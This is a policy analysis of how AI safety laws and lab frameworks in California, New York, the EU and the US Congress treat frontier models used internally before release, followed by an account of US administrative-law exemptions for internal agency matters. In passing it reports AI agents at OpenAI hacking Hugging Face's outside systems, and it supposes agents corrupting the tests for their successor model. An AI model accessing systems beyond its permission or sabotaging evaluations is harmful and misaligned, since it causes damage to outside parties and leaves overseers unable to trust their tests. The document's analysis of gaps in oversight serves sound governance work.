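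New York is stricter than California in two ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The office will have a list of the companies it oversees, but the list won't show which models they run internally.

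New York's law is weaker in other ways. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the law exempts academic research and charges large developers fees to pay for oversight. The original bill would have protected whistleblowers and required developers to hire outside auditors. MultiState reports that legislators removed the whistleblower protections and that neither state's final law requires an audit. Only an audit would have let someone outside the company check an internal-use summary against the records behind it.

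The enacted law also has lower fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no clause that plainly includes or excludes internal use. Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use but accepts that the question remains open.

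The argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing them on the market.

Pistillo's case is fairly strong for systems. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A lab that gives a new coding agent to engineers in its Paris office seems to meet this definition, wherever the lab has its headquarters. The Act also applies to organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign lab that runs an internal research system at home and shares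 the results with its European staff.

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk falls on providers of general-purpose models, so covering systems is not enough. Pistillo argues that models are covered too, based on Recital 97. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which explain its purpose.) Under this recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can't do much research without tools and permissions, so nearly every model that a lab relies on internally is part of a system. If Pistillo is right, the duties for a model begin when the lab starts using it internally.

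The biggest weakness in this argument is an exception in the same recital. The duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not answer it. A lab could argue that AI research automation is not essential because its staff could build the next model without it, only more slowly. Anthropic would find this harder to argue because Claude writes most of its code. Pistillo also notes that the European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

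The argument is also weak because it relies on a recital to settle what the articles leave unclear. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. When discussing a different recital, Pistillo rejects one reading because a recital cannot override an article, and a lab's lawyers could say the same about Recital 97. The best reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means. Pistillo's fallback is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include any use in the provider's own business. But this would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo finds it less persuasive.

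The Act's reach also depends on geography. Nobody has settled what "in the Union" means for a model that runs on American servers while engineers in Paris send it instructions. A lab could try to avoid the question by keeping a new model, and whatever it produces, away from its European staff.

### The EU's research exclusions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab might argue that this covers a model that helps with AI research. Pistillo disagrees, because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and applies the Act to it once the system is in service.

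The AI Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model that makes training runs more efficient would not.

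Pistillo recognizes that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, so size is a poor test of whether research is pure science. The purpose of research is hard to determine, since a general discovery about learning can end up in the next commercial model. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

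The word "sole" matters more than the comparison with chemicals in deciding whether the exclusion applies. A lab that plans to sell a model can hardly claim it developed the model only for science. The exclusion better fits a research model that the lab never means to release, like the one behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. Even then, the lab would have to show that the research was not aimed at its products.

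Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system is on the market or in service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering only work done before internal use begins. But it is hard to decide when testing ends. Anthropic's engineers completed software migrations with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company described as prerelease testing. A lab could describe months of productive work the same way.

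### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories agree to follow its measures. Its Safety and Security Chapter treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must assess risks over a model's whole life, including before release, and may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

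The most useful document for a regulator is the Model Report, which contains detailed evaluation results and must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. But the report is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents.

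This conclusion does not fit well with the rest of Kwon and Casper's analysis. They also accept Pistillo's reading of Recital 97, under which building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. On that reading, the company should have to provide a full Model Report when internal use starts.

### Bills in Congress

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they had released anything. Developers that had not complied could not "deploy" a system, which the bill defines as giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

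Kwon and Casper argue that this definition leaves purely internal models beyond enforcement. A lab that refused to cooperate could not release its model, but this would not deter a lab that had no plans to do so. The bill may be stronger than they suggest. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a summary of the bill, describes fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. If those fines apply to a developer that refuses a request for materials, they would cover internal models too. The department would still need to know that a model existed before it could make a request.

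Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a system tied more closely to release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes a bill under which developers would register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) their weights at least 21 days before introducing them into interstate or foreign commerce. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day that a model stayed available without compliance. The bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by its dangerous capabilities rather than by computing power, so it would cover a small but dangerous model. But the section's heading refers to testing "prior to public release", and a developer could use a model internally for months before the 21 days began.

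Neither approach has become law. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026).

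Other drafts would override state laws. In June, two House members, one from each party, proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A September Senate draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

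A federal law that replaced SB 53 and covered only release would leave internal use with less oversight than it has now. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked Senate leaders to avoid this (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

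The state laws remain in force for now. IAPP reports that the White House is using an executive order to try to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

### One model under every law

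To compare the laws, suppose a large developer finishes training a model on March 1, 2027. On March 5 it gives the model to 2,000 researchers in California, New York and Paris, who use it to build the next model. It releases the model to the public on August 1. Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and that the two Senate bills are in force.

| Law or bill | March 5: researchers get the model | March 5 to July 31 | August 1: public release |
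| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Follow the company's own framework | Confidential summaries of any internal-use risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency report |
| New York | Follow the framework; registration is already on file | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Public transparency report |
| EU, if internal use counts | Model Report to regulators | Updates after material changes; serious incident reports | Updated Model Report if the model has materially changed |
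| EU, if it does not count | Risk assessment under the Code, kept by the company | Further assessments; serious incident reports | Model Report to regulators |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Code, data and weights, if the Energy Department asks | The same | No release unless the company has complied |
| Warner's July bill | Nothing | Registration, and weights to the NSA by July 11 | Release |

The researchers use the model for 149 days before its public release. During that time, no state law requires the company to tell the public that the model exists. California would first learn of it from a confidential summary. That summary could arrive on March 31, less than four weeks after internal use began, if the company reports at the end of each quarter, or on June 30, almost four months in, if it has chosen to report every June and December. The summary has to cover only the assessments the company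 has made.

In the EU, when regulators get a detailed report depends entirely on the dispute over Recital 97. They should get it in March if Pistillo is right, and otherwise in August, after the model has been used for five months to help build its successor. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would receive the weights 128 days after the researchers did.

If the developer instead cancels the release and keeps the model for its own use, it never has to publish the transparency reports in California and New York or make the handover to the NSA. It would still have to submit the confidential summaries, and the Energy Department could still ask for the weights. In the EU, regulators would receive a Model Report only if internal use counts as placing the model on the market. A company can avoid most public duties by never releasing its model, although it gives up the revenue from selling it.

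### Do the three gaps hold up?

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. It may be unclear whether a law covers internal use. A law may rely on assessments at fixed times, even though internal models keep changing. Regulators may also not have enough information to know what is happening inside a company.

The scope of the law is uncertain in the EU, where five months of reporting depend on one recital. It is less uncertain in California than Kwon and Casper suggest. They treat the undefined word "extensively" as the threshold for regulating internal use, but in SB 53 the word limits only the clause about reviewing assessments and safeguards. A large developer must manage catastrophic risk from internal use and report on its assessments however little it uses the model. The 2,000 researchers in the example would surely count as extensive use. A team of 20 that lets the model run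 experiments around the clock would be a harder case.

The problem of changing models is worse than Kwon and Casper suggest, at least in California. The law there makes each company explain when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, but this clause refers only to the disclosures a developer owes on deployment. Kwon and Casper treat it as a supplement to the quarterly summaries, yet it doesn't cover changes to a model that stays inside the company. Suppose a company trains such a model further on private code in April and lets it launch training runs in May. The clause would require no new disclosure, though the next summary might mention the change if the company has assessed the new risk by then.

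The EU's Code handles changes better because it requires an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains access to additional tools. But the company judges what is material, and it could treat each of a long series of small changes as immaterial. Later assessments matter because early ones can fail, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did.

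The information gap is the most serious of the three. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model, read its logs or demand the test results behind a summary. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would need other evidence to recognize one. A summary can also leave out a lot without being false, as the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows.

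Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, in which regulators cannot demand information from a company until they know the law covers it. This matters less for the leading labs, since everyone knows who they are. But regulators lack a list of those labs' internal models and what each is allowed to do, and New York's registration does not provide one.

All three gaps leave important decisions to the company. It decides whether its use is extensive, whether its reporting schedule is reasonable and whether a change is material. In Europe, it also initially decides whether its research is scientific or product-oriented. This is self-classification, in which a regulated body makes the first decision about whether a rule applies to it. A regulator can disagree later, but only if it finds out what the company decided.

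### Lawsuits after the harm

States can also sue AI companies without relying on any of these definitions. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in. Eight more states sued in October over the safety of ChatGPT, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

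A lawsuit can reach internal use even without a law specific to it, and a court can order a company to produce records that SB 53 lets it keep private. But California sued four months after the break-in, and the case could take years. The case also followed an attack that the victim detected and announced. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own research, for example by corrupting the tests for its next model, no outsider would have had a reason to sue.

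## What have the labs promised?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so what the state can enforce depends heavily on what developers promise in them. Developers write the frameworks and can rewrite them, but the law requires them to publish and justify material changes. They have also made promises outside the frameworks, including an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

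### Thresholds for AI research automation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research automation, but they measure it differently.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. Models reach the lower level when their use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates, and the higher level when they can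 fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

The same model could be over one company's threshold and far below another's. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is close to Anthropic's own threshold and arguably past DeepMind's lower one, but well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily than a word like "substantially", but METR's estimate was very uncertain, so a company near its threshold has a lot of room to decide whether it has crossed it.

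Meta and xAI promised less. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither framework set a threshold for AI research automation.

The three more detailed frameworks differ in how they treat internal use:

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
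| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment of internal use | Regular risk reports, which can cover unreleased models | Covers internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier | Safety review for large-scale internal use of models that reach certain research thresholds |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
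| What the public sees | Redacted risk reports; system cards | System cards, usually at release | Model cards and safety reports, usually at release |

None of these versions requires the company to finish testing before the first employee uses a model. DeepMind's comes closest, but it covers only "large-scale" use, and the company decides what counts as large-scale. OpenAI likewise decides whether an agent is a substantial advance. At all three companies, people who work there make the final decision.

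### Weakened promises

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. The February 2026 version of its policy dropped that unconditional promise. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

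The argument about careful developers has some merit, since one company's pause doesn't bind its rivals. But it also means the promises are weakest when competition is most intense, which is when a company is most tempted to use an untested model to help build its successor.

### The White House accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump also signed it, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

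In about a page of text, the signatories wrote that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
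2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's scope is good. Its first layer begins in training, so a company can't put off its controls until release, and the accord would also cover a research model that the company never plans to sell. The clause on hacking describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

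The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although some news reports changed its "should" to "must". It sets no penalty and names no one to enforce it. The signatories did write that their companies were committed to the four layers whether or not a law required them, and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

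The accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public would have to trust audits it cannot read. Each company picks its own auditor, and the four layers include no test for whether an auditor or a board committee is independent.

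### The case for self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump justified relying on it by saying that frontier models are so complex that outsiders struggle to "get into" them, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can go after people who misuse them. Vice President JD Vance also favored working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

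The complexity argument doesn't fit well with the accord, whose third layer depends on outsiders getting into the companies' systems, as METR has already done at Anthropic and OpenAI. The FBI can investigate a criminal who misuses a model, but it is not set up to notice that a company's safety tests are failing. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which makes it the most obvious federal body to act on a broken public promise.

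A better argument is that laws go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards, which they can do much faster than Congress can amend a statute. This is a good reason to leave technical details out of a law, but a weaker reason to have no law, since a statute could require an outside audit and allow its methods to change.

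Amodei makes a different case for voluntary action in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and Amodei writes, from personal experience, that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" but acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The essay also proposes legislation, so Amodei evidently doesn't think imitation is enough.

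Critics doubted that the accord would change much. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. The six companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), but these had not prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

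On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's account of the report, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff doing something like the job in the accord's second layer, but they lacked the power to make anyone act on their warnings. The accord would "empower" such a team and give it a way to report to the board. The team's real power would depend on whether executives wait when it tells them to, and outsiders would not see that.

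Two of the signatories, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei, modestly described the accord as a start, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord gives the force no role in checking the companies' work. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed another pledge, President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the pledge lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI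 firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Internal audit

The accord's second and fourth layers resemble internal audit, in which people inside an organization check whether its controls work and report directly to its board rather than to the managers they check. The profession dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could adopt it.

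Outside groups test particular models for particular abilities, and security firms certify particular systems, but there is little evidence that anyone checks whether a company as a whole follows its own safety framework. These checks also largely leave out the risks of using models internally before release.

A Chief Audit Executive would begin by identifying the company's largest risks and propose a plan for the board to approve. The auditors could then work at three levels:

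| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and whether filters work | Fast | High |
| System | Access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring, protection of weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a model, and how warnings reach them | Slowly | Low |

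The ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements, but they make sense for models used internally. Engineers may change an internal model every few days, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditing each version may be infeasible. The rules about who can use the model, and who is alerted when it misbehaves, change much less often. Those rules also mattered in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's staff failed to pass on early warnings. An auditor could have tested for that weakness beforehand by raising a realistic false alarm and checking who received it.

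The company could hire its own auditors, contract the work out, or combine the two by having an employee run the audits and bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the combination, because employees can handle the most sensitive material while outsiders add expertise and credibility. Audits could be annual, quarterly, continuous or prompted by an event. More frequent audits stay relevant for longer but take up more of the developers' time.

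Deciding what auditors can see involves a similar tradeoff. Policies and organization charts are safe to share but show only how things are supposed to work. Interviews and incident records reveal more, and logs, code and test results reveal the most, but each additional person who can see them makes a leak more likely. A company could reduce that risk by giving auditors different levels of access, letting them examine material only in a secure room, or limiting how long they have access.

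Independence is harder to secure. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that independence would be difficult to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Auditors normally don't help fix the problems they find, because they would later have to judge their own repairs. The accord's second layer weakens this separation by asking one team both to check the controls and to ensure that problems get fixed.

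Internal auditors could discover things that no outsider would, such as a message board on an internal server. But they report to the board of directors, which decides what to do. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already have someone assess how well they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or a similar body, though they choose how to organize this. An internal audit helps directors who want to know about a problem, but it does much less if they already know and would rather not slow down.

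### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by committing to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei proposed them in the fall as the first step of a plan to slow AI development, and wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. He wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps", but this overstates the similarity, because a company could satisfy the accord's third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and reads only what the company provides.

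METR's October assessment is the clearest public account of what close access to Anthropic involves. METR took no payment and could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact nonpublic information and did so extensively. The outside investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was narrower and much shorter.

Evaluators who refuse payment from a lab are under less pressure from it, but they still depend on it for access. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and unilaterally, so it can change the terms or end the arrangement without anyone else's agreement. Expelling an evaluator after a critical report would damage its reputation. Quietly narrowing what the next evaluator could see would do much less damage, because readers of a redacted report can't easily tell that it rests on less evidence than the last one. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators,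 which would at least take away the company's choice over whether to have them.

### Pauses and shelved models

Companies have sometimes held back without a law requiring it. Besides its pauses in July and September, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and has promised a 14-day wait for new models.

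The companies gave something up by making these decisions, so they are more than publicity. But outsiders can verify only some of them. Anyone can check that OpenAI has not listed its shares and that customers cannot buy GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have no way to check whether OpenAI's researchers still use the shelved model or whether it helped build GPT-6.2. Those are the questions that matter for internal use, because a model can be shelved as a product and still write code inside the company.

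A training pause is even harder to confirm. Someone watching a data center's electricity use might notice a sharp drop, but the company could use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments, and its power use would hardly change. Outsiders also do not know what the company counts as training, or what it must fix before it resumes. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similarly hard to confirm, because only people inside the company know when it began.

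Amodei makes the largest promise of this kind almost in passing. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". There is no reason to think this insincere, but the promise takes effect only if the company's leaders change their minds, and the evidence that might change them would mostly come from internal models that nobody else can examine.

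## When could US agencies skip public procedure for internal matters?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets US agencies skip notice and comment for some internal matters. Agencies first decide for themselves what counts as internal, much as AI companies decide whether their own use of a model is "extensive" or "large-scale". But people have been able to challenge the agencies' decisions in court for 80 years, so there is a record of which decisions judges accepted and what happened while the cases were pending.

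### The two exemptions

The Act defines a rule as almost any statement in which an agency carries out, interprets or sets policy for the future, including statements about how the agency organizes itself. Under notice and comment, the agency publishes its proposal, or at least a description of the issues, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. After considering the public's comments, it must briefly explain the final rule's basis and purpose, and the rule usually cannot take effect for at least 30 days.

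Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, contains the public procedure requirements and two exemptions for internal matters. The management exemption, section 553(a)(2), covers any matter "relating to agency management or personnel". The procedure exemption, section 553(b)(A), covers "rules of agency organization, procedure, or practice".

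The management exemption is stronger than the procedure exemption because it takes a matter out of section 553 altogether. The public therefore loses its right under that section to petition the agency for a change. The procedure exemption removes only notice and comment, so the public can still petition.

An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", for example when an air accident reveals a danger that needs a new safety rule immediately. It must then state its reasons in the rule. The two internal exemptions have no such requirement, so an agency can go ahead without telling anyone that it has judged a matter to be internal.

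### The reasons offered in 1947

The earliest official explanation of the management exemption is in the *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), a guide for other agencies by the Department of Justice, which had helped draft the law. The department called the exemption "self-explanatory" and referred readers to its discussion of "internal management", a phrase from another section of the Act. That section excused agencies from publishing some information about themselves.

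In that discussion, the Department of Justice reasoned that an agency need not publish a matter that concerned only the agency itself and so did not affect the public "to any extent". Its examples were rules on employees' leave, vacations and travel. It suggested that an agency in doubt should publish, unless the public interest required secrecy.

This reasoning amounts to an effects test, which decides whether a matter is internal by how it affects outsiders, not by its subject or label. The department did not apply the 1947 version literally. If it had, most of what a large agency does would have failed the test, because most of it has some effect on somebody outside the agency. The department counted most of the work of the Bureau of the Budget, which oversaw agencies' spending plans, as internal management, even though those plans could affect the services people received.

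The Act's wording caused a second difficulty. The publication exemption covered matters relating "solely" to internal management, but Congress left "solely" out of the exemption from notice and comment. An agency could therefore argue that any rule about its staff was exempt, however much it also affected the public. The published opinions in *Stewart v. Smith*, a 1982 case about age limits for prison jobs, include the opposite argument, that the two exemptions are equivalent and the one for notice and comment is therefore "quite narrow". This argument relies on the 1947 manual, which courts have given weight because the department helped draft the Act.

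The department said less about the procedure exemption, explaining only that notice and comment was meant for substantive rules, which agencies issue under powers granted by statute. Judges later had to work out why procedural rules were exempt and which rules counted as procedural.

### What counts as procedure?

Most of the leading rulings come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. Its *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980) concerned how the Labor Department counted unemployed people. In 1974 Congress created an emergency jobs program that divided money among areas largely by how many unemployed people lived in each. The department had recently changed its counting method to rely more on a household survey and less on unemployment insurance records. It described the change in memos to state agencies and regional offices but never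 formally published it.

In January 1975 the department sent its regional office a telegram ordering a further adjustment to Maryland's figures. Maryland estimated that the adjustment cut its share of the program's main funding from about $2.36 million to $979,000 and the number of jobs from 294 to 122, and the state sued.

The department argued that a method of gathering statistics was not a rule. The court disagreed because the statistics now determined who got the money. The formula was otherwise fixed, so the department had discretion only in choosing the method. Rules about government grants are normally exempt from notice and comment, but the department had given up that exemption in its own regulations.

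The department could still have won if its counting method was procedural. The D.C. Circuit recognized that many internal practices affect outsiders, and quoted a scholar's remark that even office hours require the public to conform. It concluded that the procedure exemption covers actions that "do not themselves alter the rights or interests of parties", though they may change how people present their case to the agency. The method changed how much money Maryland would get, so it was not exempt.

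The department had compiled unemployment figures for decades before the jobs program existed. Much of the work stayed the same, but it became a public matter because Congress put the figures to a new use. An agency might therefore properly claim an exemption one year and be unable to claim it the next.

Maryland's victory had little effect on the original dispute. By 1980 the government had long since spent the money, and Maryland had received discretionary funds worth more than its estimated loss. The court applied its ruling only to future changes in the method. The department had warned that it would have to seek comments on "virtually any routine correction", but the judges replied that truly routine corrections could still be exempt.

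### From effects to value judgments

The D.C. Circuit widened the procedure exemption in *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987). Congress had told the Department of Health and Human Services to hire private groups of doctors, called peer review organizations, to check whether hospitals were billing Medicare (public insurance for older people) for unnecessary care. The department issued some regulations with notice and comment, but put much of the detail in manuals, directives and contracts without taking comment.

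One 70-page manual required reviewers to check a random sample of at least 5% of hospital admissions, and every permanent pacemaker implant. If they found a significant pattern of unnecessary admissions in an area of medicine, they had to check every admission in that area. The American Hospital Association, which represented about 6,000 hospitals, petitioned the department in October 1984 for a full set of regulations. It sued the following January, after the department missed the requested deadline for an answer. The trial judge found most of the documents invalid.

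The appeals court reversed that decision. Hospitals already had to show that care was reasonable and medically necessary, and the manual changed only how often reviewers checked this. The court said the manual would "surely" have needed notice and comment if it had set a new standard for some treatment or told reviewers to presume that certain operations were improper.

The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that its test had changed. Judges had once asked whether a procedure had a "substantial impact" on outsiders. They now asked whether it contained a "substantive value judgment" or signaled that the agency was endorsing or condemning some kind of behavior. The test changed because even plainly procedural measures affect people to some degree. The court had already moved away from the older test in a related area in *Cabais v. Egger* (1982), when it found that a trial judge had been wrong to require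 notice and comment for letters about unemployment insurance solely because the letters had a substantial impact.

The older test was too broad, since a new filing deadline can have a large impact on anyone who misses it. But under the newer test, an agency can impose considerable burdens on outsiders as long as it doesn't change the formal standard. A hospital that has to justify every pacemaker will spend more on paperwork and may become more cautious in borderline cases. The court regarded such burdens as incidental.

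The courts also disagreed about who counted as an outsider. The trial judge had considered the burden on the peer review organizations. The appeals court thought this was a mistake because the organizations were doing the government's work under contract, so only effects on the hospitals counted. The appeals court found no legal duty to seek comments. In 1989 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, still urged the department to do more to publish peer review rules that substantially affected hospitals, doctors or patients.

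For a time, the newer test seemed likely to require notice and comment for more rules than the old one. In *Air Transport Association v. Department of Transportation* (1990), the D.C. Circuit required notice and comment for the procedures that aviation regulators used to impose fines, because the court thought those procedures encoded a value judgment about how to balance fairness to the accused against efficiency. Almost any procedure involves such a judgment. The ruling lost its force when the dispute became moot and the court vacated it.

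The D.C. Circuit rejected such a broad reading in *Jem Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. FCC* (1994). In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations, had adopted "hard look" rules for applications for new commercial FM stations. Under these rules it dismissed JEM's application because it gave inconsistent locations for its tower, without letting the company correct the mistake. JEM complained that the FCC had adopted this part of the rules without proper notice and comment.

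The court ruled for the FCC because the hard look rules had not changed the standards for deciding who deserved a license, and a preference for processing applications efficiently was not the kind of value judgment that makes a rule substantive. JEM still lost its chance at the license, just as it would have if the FCC had rejected its application on the merits. The FCC changed the rules in August 1992, but only for new applications.

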